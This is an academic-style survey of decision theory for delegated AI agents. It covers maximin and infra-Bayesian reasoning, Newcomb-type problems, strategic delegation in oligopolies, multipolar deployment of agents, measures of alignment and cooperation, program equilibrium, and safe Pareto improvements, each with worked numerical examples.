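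The proof assumes that the true universe, with the agent in it, is among the possibilities the agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this assumption with an idealised agent that considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. No real program could do this. Aryal and colleagues argue that we can't expect a real agent to have a correct model among its hypotheses, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex as it is.

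## Should the agent prepare for the worst response?

An agent with no correct model of the other parties can still prepare for the worst they might do. Under the maximin rule, it chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. The rule is meant for Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities. For example, a pricing agent may know that its competitor will either match a price cut or ignore it, but have no idea which is more likely. The alternative is to assign probabilities anyway and average over the possible response rules.

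### Maximin and averaging in the Up/Down game

In the Up/Down game, Up gives the agent 1 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down gives 2 and 4. If the other party's column doesn't depend on the agent's row, Left is the worst column for either row. Up guarantees 1 and Down guarantees 2, so Down is the maximin choice. Randomising between the rows would guarantee less than 2.

Now suppose the agent knows that the other party will see its commitment and play a best response. Up leads to Right and gives the agent 3, while Down leads to Left and gives it 2. Because each row has only one possible response, that response is also the worst one, so the maximin choice is Up.

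To average over the two cases, the agent needs a probability. Let *q* be the probability that the other party best-responds to the commitment, and suppose that it otherwise plays Left. The agent then expects

- from Up: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
- from Down: 2

Up is better when *q* > 1/2. The threshold is the same if an unresponsive party plays Right, because Down beats Up by 1 against either fixed column and Up beats Down by 1 against a party that responds. If the other party can also see a commitment to randomize, playing Up just over a third of the time gives an expected payoff of about 5/3 + 2*q*. This beats Down when *q* > 1/6.

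If a commitment gains *G* when the others respond to it and loses *L* when they don't, it is worth making when the probability *q* that they respond is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). Weber's agent stood to gain $999,000 or lose $1,000 by taking one box, so taking it was worthwhile when *q* > 0.001.

An agent may also know *q* only roughly. If it knows that *q* is between 0.6 and 0.9, it can apply maximin to that range. The worst case for Up is *q* = 0.6, where its expected payoff is still 2.2.

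| What the agent considers possible | Up guarantees | Down guarantees | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either column, whatever the agent does | 1 | 2 | Down |
| Best response to a visible commitment | 3 | 2 | Up |
| Either of the above | 1 | 2 | Down |
| Best response with probability 0.6 to 0.9, otherwise Left | 2.2 | 2 | Up |
| Best response with probability 0.3 to 0.9, otherwise Left | 1.6 | 2 | Down |

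The agent is equally pessimistic in every row, and the rows differ only in which responses it considers. If the agent has visibly committed to Up, the other party can hold it to 1 only by playing Left and giving up the 2 it could get from Right. The agent can reasonably exclude this response if it knows the other party's payoffs, but not if it knows only its own.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

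Averaging has its own problem when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to what actually happens if one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. If none does, convergence isn't guaranteed without other strong assumptions. The agent also can't start by considering all environments equally possible, according to theorems cited in Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

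Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the environment is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. These distributions can differ in any way on the odd bits. A Bayesian agent would also have to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and could be confidently wrong about them.

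The agent scores a policy under one hypothesis by its lower expectation, which is the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives it. This makes the agent less cautious than one that judges a policy by its worst possible outcome. If every distribution in the set treats a coin as fair, the lower expectation of a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails is 5, so the agent prefers the bet to a certain payoff of 4.

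The hypotheses themselves have ordinary prior probabilities. If hypothesis *h* has probability *w*ₕ, a policy π is worth

Σ *w*ₕ · (min over μ in *h* of *E*μ[*u* | π]),

where *E*μ[*u* | π] is the expected utility of π under the distribution μ. The calculation with *q* in the Up/Down game is a small example. One hypothesis, with probability *q*, is that the other party best-responds to the commitment. The other is that it plays some column regardless, and the agent has no idea which. The worst column is Left, so the agent chooses Up when *q* > 1/2, as before.

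### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maximin agent can come to disagree with its own best plan if it updates each distribution in the usual way. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
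- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

| Policy | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Among policies that don't randomise, always saying "tails" has the best worst case. Suppose the coin then lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so ordinary updating leaves the agent as unsure as before about which one it is in. Saying "heads" scores 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" scores 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although "heads" is clearly worse by the standard of its original plan.

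An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by storing two more numbers with each distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset *b*. It values a payoff function *f* at

λ · *E*μ[*f*] + *b*

and takes the lowest such value in the set. When the agent observes something, it updates each member of the set as follows:

1. Remove the branches that the observation has ruled out.
2. Multiply the weight by the probability that the distribution gave to the observation.
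3. Add to the offset what the agent's policy would have earned in the removed branches, multiplied by their probability and the old weight.

It then rescales the whole set so that a payoff that is always 0 is worth 0 and a payoff that is always 1 is worth 1.

In the coin example, both weights become 0.5. The agent would have said "tails" after tails, so the offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Before rescaling, which doesn't affect the ranking, the two answers are worth

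- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS
- "tails": 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS

The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, exactly as they were before the coin landed, so the agent says "tails".

The weights matter when the observation was more likely under one distribution than the other. If its probability was 50% under one and 1% under the other, the agent shouldn't treat them as equally credible afterwards. But the weights alone would give the less credible distribution too much influence, because multiplying its payoff by 0.01 makes it look like the worst case. The offset corrects this by including what the agent would have earned in the other 99% of cases.

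Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can't keep its beliefs separate from its goals, because it needs to know its payoffs to calculate the offset. In return, it gains a consistency that the earlier policy-scoring agents achieved only by ignoring their observations when choosing a policy.

### Ruling out wrong predictions

Plain maximin recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem. One box might be empty, whereas both boxes contain at least $1,000. Kosoy and Appel get the opposite answer by changing what happens when the predictor is wrong. In their hypothesis the predictor may make any prediction at all, but the agent receives an infinite reward if its action proves the prediction false. The agent's experience can't contradict this hypothesis, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. The possible results are now

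- one box: $1,000,000 if the prediction was right, infinite if it was wrong
- both boxes: $1,000 if the prediction was right, infinite if it was wrong

The worst case is always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a contradiction. A branch where the agent's action doesn't match the predicted policy loses its probability, so it can no longer be the worst case. The agent again takes one box. A learner that faces the problem repeatedly and has this model among its hypotheses can achieve low regret only if it also converges to taking one box.

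An optimist that judged each option by its best case would also take one box if wrong predictions carried an infinite penalty, so this result does not depend on pessimism. Both agents take one box because they assume that the prediction matches the policy, much as Wolpert and Benford's Fearful did with a perfect predictor.

The same method, combined with the offsets, handles counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the predictor expected the agent to pay, the offset is $500,000 and paying costs half of $100, so paying is worth $499,950. If it expected the agent to refuse, the offset is zero and refusing is worth nothing. The other two combinations involve wrong predictions and can't be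 the worst case. The agent therefore pays, while causal and evidential decision theorists keep the $100.

The method has trouble with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction false and doesn't get the infinite reward. Every policy then has a worst case of $1,000 or less, so the agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box.

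Kosoy told Filan that the method requires "pseudo-causality", meaning nothing may depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The transparent problem would meet this condition if the predictor occasionally filled the box at random. The agent would then have some chance of proving the prediction false, and even a tiny chance of an infinite reward keeps the wrong prediction from being the worst case.

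### What the 2026 experiments tested

Aryal and colleagues turned this theory into a working agent for simple repeated choices. The agent stores only the corners of each set, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and updating doesn't create new corners. When its set contains a single distribution, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian, and it did so exactly in four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds.

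The next test involves Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always chooses arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

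Each Bayesian agent in this comparison started out certain that the probabilities were at one particular corner of the allowed ranges. Only one of the four corners, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread its prior evenly over the ranges would also choose arm 2, but they argue that a Bayesian needs a prior and the ranges don't supply one.

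The Newcomb test, with its payoffs of $1 and $10, involved no Knightian uncertainty, because the agent knew the whole setup. Let α be the predictor's accuracy. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor expects one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average payoff is

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*),

which increases with *p* when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent had only one model to consider, so its worst case was simply its expected payoff. Any agent that scored policies by their expected payoff would have done the same. The test therefore supports scoring policies but provides no evidence for pessimism.

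Pessimism would have mattered if the agent had known only that the accuracy was somewhere between 50% and 100%:

| Policy | Average payoff | Worst case | Average if every accuracy is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10α | 5 | 7.5 |
| Always both boxes | 11 − 10α | 1 | 3.5 |
| Toss a coin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Maximin recommends tossing a coin, which pays 5.5 at any accuracy. An agent that averaged would take one box.

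The last experiment, the trap bandit, measured how much pessimism helps and how much it hurts. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents it was compared with also had a prior probability that the world was risky. The figures here are for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

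| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its earnings to about 0.3 a round, when it could have earned 0.7.

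The prior has to be far too optimistic for the Bayesian agent to choose the trapped arm. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of that arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. On those figures, the arm that gives rewards more often earns 0.4 more per pull on average in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. An agent that knows which arm this is and thinks the world is risky with probability *x* should avoid it when 9.6*x* > 0.4(1 − *x*), or *x* > 4%. An agent whose designer had no information about the risk and put it at 50% would also have avoided the trap. The Bayesian agent chose the trapped arm because it put the risk at 1% when it was 99%.

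Aryal and colleagues limited their agent to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiments show that the theory can run on a computer, but they don't yet show that it helps an agent deal with people or programs whose responses it doesn't know.

### The price of caution

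An agent that prepares for the worst may never learn that the others are harmless. In the bandit with unknown ranges, it keeps choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its odds when the agent switches. This is a good reason if somebody is trying to trick the agent, but otherwise the agent may lose as much as 0.3 in reward per round forever.

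A cautious pricing agent that never cuts its price for fear of a price war has the same problem, because it won't find out how its competitor would have reacted. In the Up/Down game, an agent that considers every column possible keeps playing Down. Down is also the only ratifiable policy when the other party responds to the agent's policy.

Maximin also ignores how much the agent could gain. In Weber's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent using maximin takes both boxes if it can't rule out that the box is empty and the being can't refill it. It gives up a possible gain of $999,000 to avoid a possible loss of $1,000. Under a less extreme rule, minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is $1,000 for one-boxing and $999,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. Minimax regret doesn't help in the Up/Down game, where each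 row can be worse than the other by 1.

Infra-Bayesians can reply that their agents weight each hypothesis, including the disastrous ones, by its prior probability. Suppose a shop's agent gives a probability of 5% to the hypothesis that a competitor will bankrupt the shop whatever the shop does. This hypothesis lowers the value of every price by the same amount, so the agent can ignore it and choose the best price under its other hypotheses. But a hypothesis that the competitor will bankrupt the shop only if the shop cuts its price does affect the choice, so somebody has to decide how probable it is. The theory therefore still needs prior probabilities, though not for every detail.

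Infra-Bayesians mainly argue that ordinary Bayesians have no better alternative, since no ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is true either. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis only has to be right about some property of the world. Kosoy says that if the real world belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. The agent then has a lower bound on its expected payoff however the unknown parts behave, which an agent that planned for the best case would lack.

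That bound is more useful in some games than in others. In a zero-sum game, the other party wants the agent to do badly, so preparing for the worst is the right approach. For other games, Kosoy conjectured in 2021 that infra-Bayesian agents settle on rationalizable strategies, meaning those that a player could justify by some belief about rational opponents, and earn at least the maximin payoff among them. In the Up/Down game, this would guarantee only 2, because Down dominates Up and is therefore the agent's only rationalizable choice. The agent can do better by committing to Up only if it has a hypothesis in which the other party sees the commitment and responds to it.

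### Who chooses the set of responses?

A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but it supports a weaker guarantee. The agent in the trap bandit did well in risky worlds partly because Aryal and colleagues had included those worlds among its hypotheses. Its caution and its guarantee would not have protected it if both arms had been trapped.

A principal may find it easier to say which responses are possible than how likely they are. Suppose that cutting the price earns a shop an extra $500 a day if the competitor ignores the cut, loses it $200 if the competitor matches it, and loses it $2,000 if the competitor starts a price war. If the principal knows that the competitor can't afford a price war, excluding that response reduces the largest possible loss from $2,000 to $200. An agent using maximin would still leave the price alone, because doing so loses nothing.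 An agent that averaged over the other two responses would cut the price if it thought the chance of being ignored was above 2/7, or about 29%. The maximin agent would cut the price only if the principal also ruled out matching, which would amount to specifying the competitor's response.

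## What if the other parties respond to the objective itself?

The objective a principal gives its agent can change how others respond, so the principal doesn't always have to guess their response. Others who know the objective can often predict what the agent will do. A visible objective is therefore a commitment, and a principal may do better with an agent whose goals differ from its own.

In the Up/Down game, suppose the principal adds 2 to the agent's reward for playing Up. Up then gives the agent 3 or 5 instead of 1 or 3, while Down still gives it 2 or 4, so it plays Up whatever it expects the other party to do. If the other party sees the bonus, it plays Right. The principal's own payoffs haven't changed, so it gets 3, compared with 2 if the agent shared its goals. Any bonus above 1 has the same effect.

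If the other party doesn't know about the bonus, it expects Down and plays Left. The agent plays Up anyway, and the principal gets 1. An announcement alone shouldn't convince the other party, because the principal would do best to announce the bonus and secretly leave it out.

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed in 1960 that extortionists hire sadists for a similar reason. Carrying out a threat that has already failed brings no profit, so a victim may doubt that a businesslike extortionist would do it, but not that a sadist would. Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985. His article, *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (reprinted, online edition 2009), describes a firm considering entering a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight, and once the firm has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. If the monopolist's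 manager maximises profit, the manager will accommodate, so the firm enters. A manager who cared mainly about market share would fight, and a firm that knew this would stay out, which is the most profitable result for the monopolist.

### Two owners and their managers

Matters are more complicated when both sides can choose their agents' objectives. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms that sell the same product. The owners first choose their managers' contracts. The managers, who know both contracts, then decide how much to produce. Each manager maximises

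α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue,

where the owner chooses α. Revenue is profit plus costs, so a manager with α = 0.8 acts as if each unit cost only 80% of what it really costs. He therefore produces more than a manager who cares only about profit.

Let the price be *A* minus the two firms' total output, let each unit cost *c*, and let *m* = *A* − *c*. Suppose the contracts make the managers act as if the unit cost were lower by *d₁* and *d₂*. The first manager's best response to an output of *q₂* is then (*m* + *d₁* − *q₂*)/2, and the second manager's has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

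*q₁* = (*m* + 2*d₁* − *d₂*)/3,

and the price exceeds the true unit cost by (*m* − *d₁* − *d₂*)/3. Multiplying these gives the first owner's profit:

(*m* + 2*d₁* − *d₂*)(*m* − *d₁* − *d₂*)/9.

There are three cases to compare:

- If both managers maximise profit, *d₁* = *d₂* = 0 and each firm earns *m*²/9.
- If only the first owner distorts the objective, her best choice is *d₁* = *m*/4. She earns *m*²/8 and her rival earns *m*²/16.
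- If both owners distort, the first owner's best choice is *d₁* = (*m* − *d₂*)/4, and the second owner's is the mirror image. Both therefore choose *m*/5, and each earns 2*m*²/25.

With *A* = 120 and *c* = 60, so that *m* = 60, the results are

| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 20 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
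| Only the first owner distorts | 30 | 15 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| Both owners distort | 24 | 24 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

The first owner gains from distorting alone because the rival manager expects her firm to produce a lot and cuts his output from 20 to 15. But the rival owner has the same incentive. If one owner distorts by the equilibrium amount and the other goes back to pure profit, the one who goes back earns 256 instead of 288. So both distort, and each earns 112 less than if neither had. An objective that helps one designer can hurt all of them when everyone uses it, although here customers benefit from the lower price.

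In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini describe this as a prisoner's dilemma and find that it can disappear if owners have to bargain with their managers over the contracts.

The result reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. Each owner then wants a manager who sets high prices, because this encourages the rival to raise its prices too. Suppose each firm sells 33 units, minus its own markup over cost, plus half its rival's markup. Managers who maximise profit choose a markup of 22, sell 22 units and earn 484. If the owners can make their managers overestimate the unit cost, both will choose an overestimate of 3. The markup rises to 24, sales fall to 21, and each firm earns 504. This time both owners gain at their customers' expense. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) likewise finds that delegation makes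 competition stronger when firms choose quantities and weaker when they choose prices.

A designer therefore can't tell which way to distort an objective without knowing how rivals will respond. The direction also depends on the contracts available. According to *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), the difference between price and quantity competition disappears if owners have enough power over their managers' incentives, for example by tying pay to the rival's profit as well. The evidence from real companies is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested such a model on managers' pay and failed to confirm its predictions.

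All of this assumes the managers know each other's contracts. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption by saying that contracts change rarely, so competitors have time to learn them, and that every owner wants her manager's incentives to be known. But an owner also has a reason to lie about those incentives. When only the first owner distorts them, she could publish the contract that rewards sales and privately tell her manager to maximise profit. The rival would still produce 15, her manager would produce 22.5, and her profit would rise from 450 to about 506. If the rival suspects this, he will ignore the published contract, and both firms will go back to producing 20.

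### Agents from different designers

Several AI developers that release agents into the same world are in a similar position to the owners. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Jesse Clifton models their situation as a game in which each developer, or principal, chooses a learning algorithm to act for it indefinitely. He assumes that each agent's reward captures exactly what its principal values. Ideally, the agents would produce a good result for everybody, by some agreed standard of welfare, and no principal would gain by replacing its agent. Even principals that agree on the standard can fail to achieve this, for two reasons.

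One problem is that the game has many equilibria. Clifton's example is a repeated game of Chicken in which the first driver has more to gain than the second. If the drivers take turns swerving, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5 a round. If the first driver swerves twelve times for every seven times the second does, both average about 0.9. Each arrangement is fair in its own way, and each can be an equilibrium if the drivers punish departures from it. But suppose two developers train their agents on different arrangements. Sooner or later, each agent's arrangement will require the other to swerve, so they will crash and each will punish the other for it. Neither developer could have discovered this by testing its own agents against each other.

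The other reason is that the agents may start with different beliefs about facts that only one of them knows. Suppose an agent threatens to do 100 of damage unless its target pays 20. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, and should pay if it thinks the probability is above 20%. Suppose the threatener thinks the target puts the probability at 30%, but the target puts it at 10%. The threatener binds itself because it expects payment, the target refuses, and the damage follows, which is the worst result for both.

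The target would have paid if both had started from 30%, and the threatener wouldn't have made the threat if both had started from 10%. Clifton concludes that agents with a common starting probability never carry out threats. But the threatener would still collect its 20 if the common probability were 30%, so the target has a reason to argue for a low one.

Clifton therefore doesn't think the agents can simply report their beliefs and average them. He suggests instead that the principals agree beforehand on a rule for deriving probabilities from data that both agents can see. They could also build a single agent together, agree on a complete set of agents, or agree only on how their agents will bargain when the stakes are high. The last option is the least demanding, but each principal still has to be sure that the others' agents will follow the agreed procedure.

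### Measuring control and cooperation

Clifton sets aside the possibility that an agent doesn't want what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) includes it by using two payoff tables, one for the agents and one for their principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car alone and 0 to each if both take it. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4.

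Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to a best response, given what the other agents do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match their combined welfare. It is 1 only if they all want the same thing.
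- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best available outcome the agents manage to close. In the example it is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they split up.

Any combination of these values is possible, so success on three doesn't guarantee the fourth. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always plays a best response, the only equilibrium can waste almost all the available welfare. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical.

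Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. If every agent's preferences are scaled in the same proportion to its principal's, the principals' average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

(4*K*/*n*) · Σ *sᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*) + *k*[(*w₀* − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w₀*)].

The first term is the loss from misalignment, where *n* is the number of principals, *IAᵢ* is the alignment of agent *i*, *sᵢ* is the strength of its principal's preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences. In the second term, *k* converts the agents' welfare into the principals'. The agents' average welfare is *w*\* at best, *w₀* in their worst equilibrium, and *w*ₑ in the worst outcome consistent with the size of their mistakes. *CC* is their collective capability. If the cars are perfectly aligned with their passengers and make no mistakes,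 only the last part remains. With *CC* = 0, it is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

The condition about scale matters because if one agent states its preferences in numbers ten times as large as another's, even agents that cooperate perfectly to maximise the total will give its principal too much weight. The result will be Pareto-optimal for the principals, but it may not have the highest total welfare.

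In simulations of small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, which required observing the agents act both alone and together. But their samples included the true payoffs of agents and principals, which a principal with something to hide would not supply.

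The theorem concerns what the principals get on average, and a single principal can still gain from misalignment. When one owner in the two-firm example rewards sales, her manager no longer shares her goals, but her profit rises from 400 to 450. The firms' combined profit falls from 800 to 675. Sourbut and colleagues don't focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agents, so their measures don't show whether a principal would want a perfectly aligned agent.

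### Programs that read one another's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each principal submit a program that can read the other programs before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no principal would gain by submitting a different one. In the two-firm example, both owners could submit this rule:

- If the other firm's program is identical to this one, produce 15.
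- Otherwise, produce 20.

If both do, the price is 90 and each firm earns 450. An owner who submits anything else faces an output of 20, and the most she can earn against that is 400. Neither owner has to trust the other, because each program's response depends on the other's code. (A competition authority might well regard this as collusion.)

The first weakness is that the comparison is so strict that two programs that do the same thing but differ by one space won't match. The second is that there are too many equilibria. Suppose the programs punish a mismatch by producing 60, which leaves a competitor no way to make a profit. Any division of the maximum joint profit of 900 can then be an equilibrium. If one owner writes a program to get 600 and the other writes one to split the profit equally, both programs will produce 60, the price will fall to zero, and each firm will lose 3,600.

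*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses the second weakness. Its programs first compute what they would do by default. If the default outcome is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with one that is at least as good for everyone. In the example, two programs that were about to flood the market could produce 20 each instead. This helps both owners, given the programs' defaults. But an owner who expects to lose so little from a failed demand may choose a more aggressive default, and the guarantee that no one ends up worse off doesn't cover that change.

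Program equilibrium largely avoids the problem of misreported objectives because the programs respond to each other's code, not to stated goals. It requires a guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that will run. For short programs, a trusted third party could provide this by running them itself. This is harder with a large learned model, because even if its owner publishes all its weights, no one can tell from them what the model will do. Others could run the model to find out, as in the joint simulations of Kovarik and colleagues, provided it can't detect that it is being simulated.

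### Changing both objectives at once

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a different remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, for principals who can't predict how their agents will play and may not agree on what to expect. It is a change to the game that leaves every principal at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever the agents would have done without the change.

For example, suppose two companies' agents are in a dispute, and each can press its claim or yield. The payoffs are

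| | Press | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −6, −6 | 3, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each agent loses 6 in a clash because both use lawyers. In arbitration each would lose only 2, and the other payoffs would be the same. But if only one agent uses lawyers, it gets 5 and the other gets −8, so using lawyers is the dominant choice.

Telling the agents to use arbitration could backfire on its own, because they may press more often when a clash costs less. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each presses a quarter of the time when a clash costs 6, and the companies average 0.75. When a clash costs 2, each presses half the time, and the average falls to 0.5.

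So the companies also tell their agents to act as if a clash still cost 6. The agents then face the same numbers as before and should play the same way, but a clash really costs only 2. The companies now average 1 in the same equilibrium. They are better off than before if there is a clash and no worse off if there isn't, so they don't have to agree about which equilibrium their agents will play.

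This assumes that agents never choose dominated actions and that removing those actions doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible for competent agents but could fail for agents that react to how the game is described. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who chooses the game for others. Whether Alice and Bob would do better to play Chicken or to receive $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken, but some games are better for both than others whichever equilibrium they choose.

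The scheme is very vulnerable to secret changes of objective. The first company could agree to the plan and privately tell its agent that a clash costs only 2. If the other agent still presses a quarter of the time, the first agent should always press, which raises its company's average from 1 to 1.75 and lowers the other's to −0.5. The change is hard to detect because others can see whether an agent uses lawyers, but not what cost it was told to assign to a clash.

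A company might also lie openly about its payoffs. Suppose the first company falsely claims that it would lose 10 in a clash with lawyers, and both agents use that figure. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the other agent now presses only one time in six. The first company's average payoff rises to about 1.17, and the other's falls to about 0.92.

### Promises that others can check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) accept that agreements to change objectives require a lot of insight into how an agent decides, which seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. They look for improvements that depend only on promises that others can see being kept, so that courts or the players' reputations can enforce them.

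The main example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Either could also claim the whole seaway, but this is a dominated choice. Before deciding, the countries agree to play a "token game", in which each secretly writes "announce" or "navy". They promise to carry out a particular plan for each pair of answers.

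| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before and should make the same choices. The plans use outcomes that the countries would never reach on their own. If both claim the whole seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second −1. A lottery that gives the first country the stronger role two-thirds of the time yields the 5 and 2 in the table. (The printed paper gives −5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit the formula. An even lottery between mutual announcements and war gives the required −4.)

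Nobody has to inspect the countries' objectives, and a public random draw shows which plan they must follow. But the agreement may require them to fight a war that both would rather call off. If they expect to call it off, writing "navy" becomes less dangerous, and they may write it more often. The agreement therefore has to bind them even when both want to break it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a way around this in which the players sell a stake in the outcome. In their version of Chicken, both drivers lose 9 if they crash, and every other outcome gives them a combined 6. The players write down their moves but always carry out a harmless outcome worth 6 in total. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the written moves would have given, and any surplus goes to an outsider who has bought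 the right to it. If both write "dare", the outsider collects 24. In the equilibrium where both randomise, this happens on average once in 36 games, so the right is worth about 0.67, and the players share whatever the outsider pays for it.

Nobody crashes, and the outsider has a reason to enforce the agreement. However, the players must not be able to commit to daring before the sale, since they could then raise the price by making a crash more likely. The outsider must have no influence on the players' moves, and the players must not learn anything about each other from the price.

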